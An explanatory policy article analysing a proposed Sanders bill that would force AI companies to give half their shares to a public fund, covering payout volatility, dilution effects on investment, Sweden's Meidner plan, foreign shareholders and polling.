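Sanders's office answers worries about losses by saying that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the loss, not the government. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if the fund halved in value, the payments would halve too, and anyone who had come to rely on $820 a year would get $410.

Norway's fund lost 14 per cent in 2022 even though it held shares in thousands of companies across many industries. The value of a fund that held only AI companies would swing much more. Payments under the Sanders bill would quickly reflect those swings, because the bill bases each payment on the fund's average value during a single year. Alaska uses a five-year average, so if its fund's value suddenly halved, the amount available would fall by only about 10 per cent in the first year.

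Even so, AI shares would give people some insurance against losing their wages to AI. The fund would also own a half stake in chipmakers, data centres and model developers, so its returns would depend little on which of them kept the profit. New companies would join once their sales passed $200 million.

### Expropriation and investment

The owners of AI companies see the Sanders plan as confiscation. The American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not for money it collects in tax, so the bill's survival in court would depend partly on whether judges counted its demand for half a company's shares as a tax.

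Most households would probably still gain from it. If Americans owned all $14 trillion of the companies, in the same proportions as they own public shares, the average household in the poorer half would hold about $2,150 in these shares. It would lose about $1,080 once and receive about $2,150 every year. The average household in the top 1 per cent would lose about $2.9 million. These figures are rough because foreigners own many of the shares and founders own far more than this calculation assumes, but no plausible correction would reverse the pattern.

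A better objection is that the Sanders bill would discourage investment. A one-off tax on existing wealth does little harm if investors believe the government won't repeat it, but the bill would repeat it each time a company issued new shares, by requiring the company to give the fund an equal number free.

For example, a company might be worth $200 billion, with half owned by the fund and half by private investors. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that turns out to be worth what it cost. The company is now worth $210 billion, and the fund still owns half, or $105 billion. The new investors' shares must be worth the $10 billion they paid, or they would not have bought them. That leaves the original private owners with $95 billion, so they have lost $5 billion on a project that broke even. For them to lose nothing, the data centre would have to be worth $20 billion,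 twice its cost.

Giving shares to employees would also trigger the charge, making it harder for start-ups to recruit people by offering them shares. Companies could avoid the problem by borrowing, since the fund would then bear half the cost as well as take half the gain, but heavy debts would make them more likely to fail. The owners of a start-up with just under $200 million in sales might lose half the company by signing one more contract.

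Congress could remove most of this damage by letting new share sales dilute the fund's stake as they do any other owner's. In the example, the fund would keep its $100 billion of shares and end up with 47.6 per cent of the company. Over many years its percentage would shrink, and a later government could decide whether to buy more.

Sweden considered a more gradual approach in the 1970s. The trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to union-run funds. If yearly profits were a tenth of a company's value, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. This slow pace would have given owners decades to adjust, but it also left them time to organise against the plan. After huge protests by business owners, the government introduced a much weaker scheme in 1984, in which the funds bought shares with tax revenue.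 A new government abolished it in the early 1990s.

Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the Sanders bill to put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill has rules against moving to avoid the tax, but no American law can make future founders start their companies in America.

### People in other countries

The bill's findings describe AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence", but the bill would give the proceeds only to people in the United States, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If 4 per cent of the $7 trillion fund were paid out to everyone in the world, each person would get about $34.

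The plan would even take wealth from foreign shareholders. Norway's fund owned more than 1 per cent of Nvidia in 2025, and issuing free shares to the American government would halve the value of that holding and those of foreign pension savers. Other governments can tax AI companies on their local sales, which is probably the most practical way for them to share in the gains. They can also buy shares, as Norway has, though a country as poor as Bangladesh can't buy enough to be useful.

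### What Americans think

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults in the summer of 2026, and 69 per cent supported forcing AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). With a sample of that size, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than two or three percentage points.

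The question's wording matters more, as Stanciuc acknowledges. People might have answered differently if it had mentioned a payment of $820 a year, or the loss of half the AI shares in their own retirement accounts. They had also not yet heard a serious campaign against the idea, which could cost AI companies' owners up to $7 trillion. California's voters narrowly rejected a much milder tax on billionaires after its opponents ran a very expensive campaign. Sanders told reporters that AI companies' ability to spend against their political opponents already makes it harder to talk to the companies' leaders.
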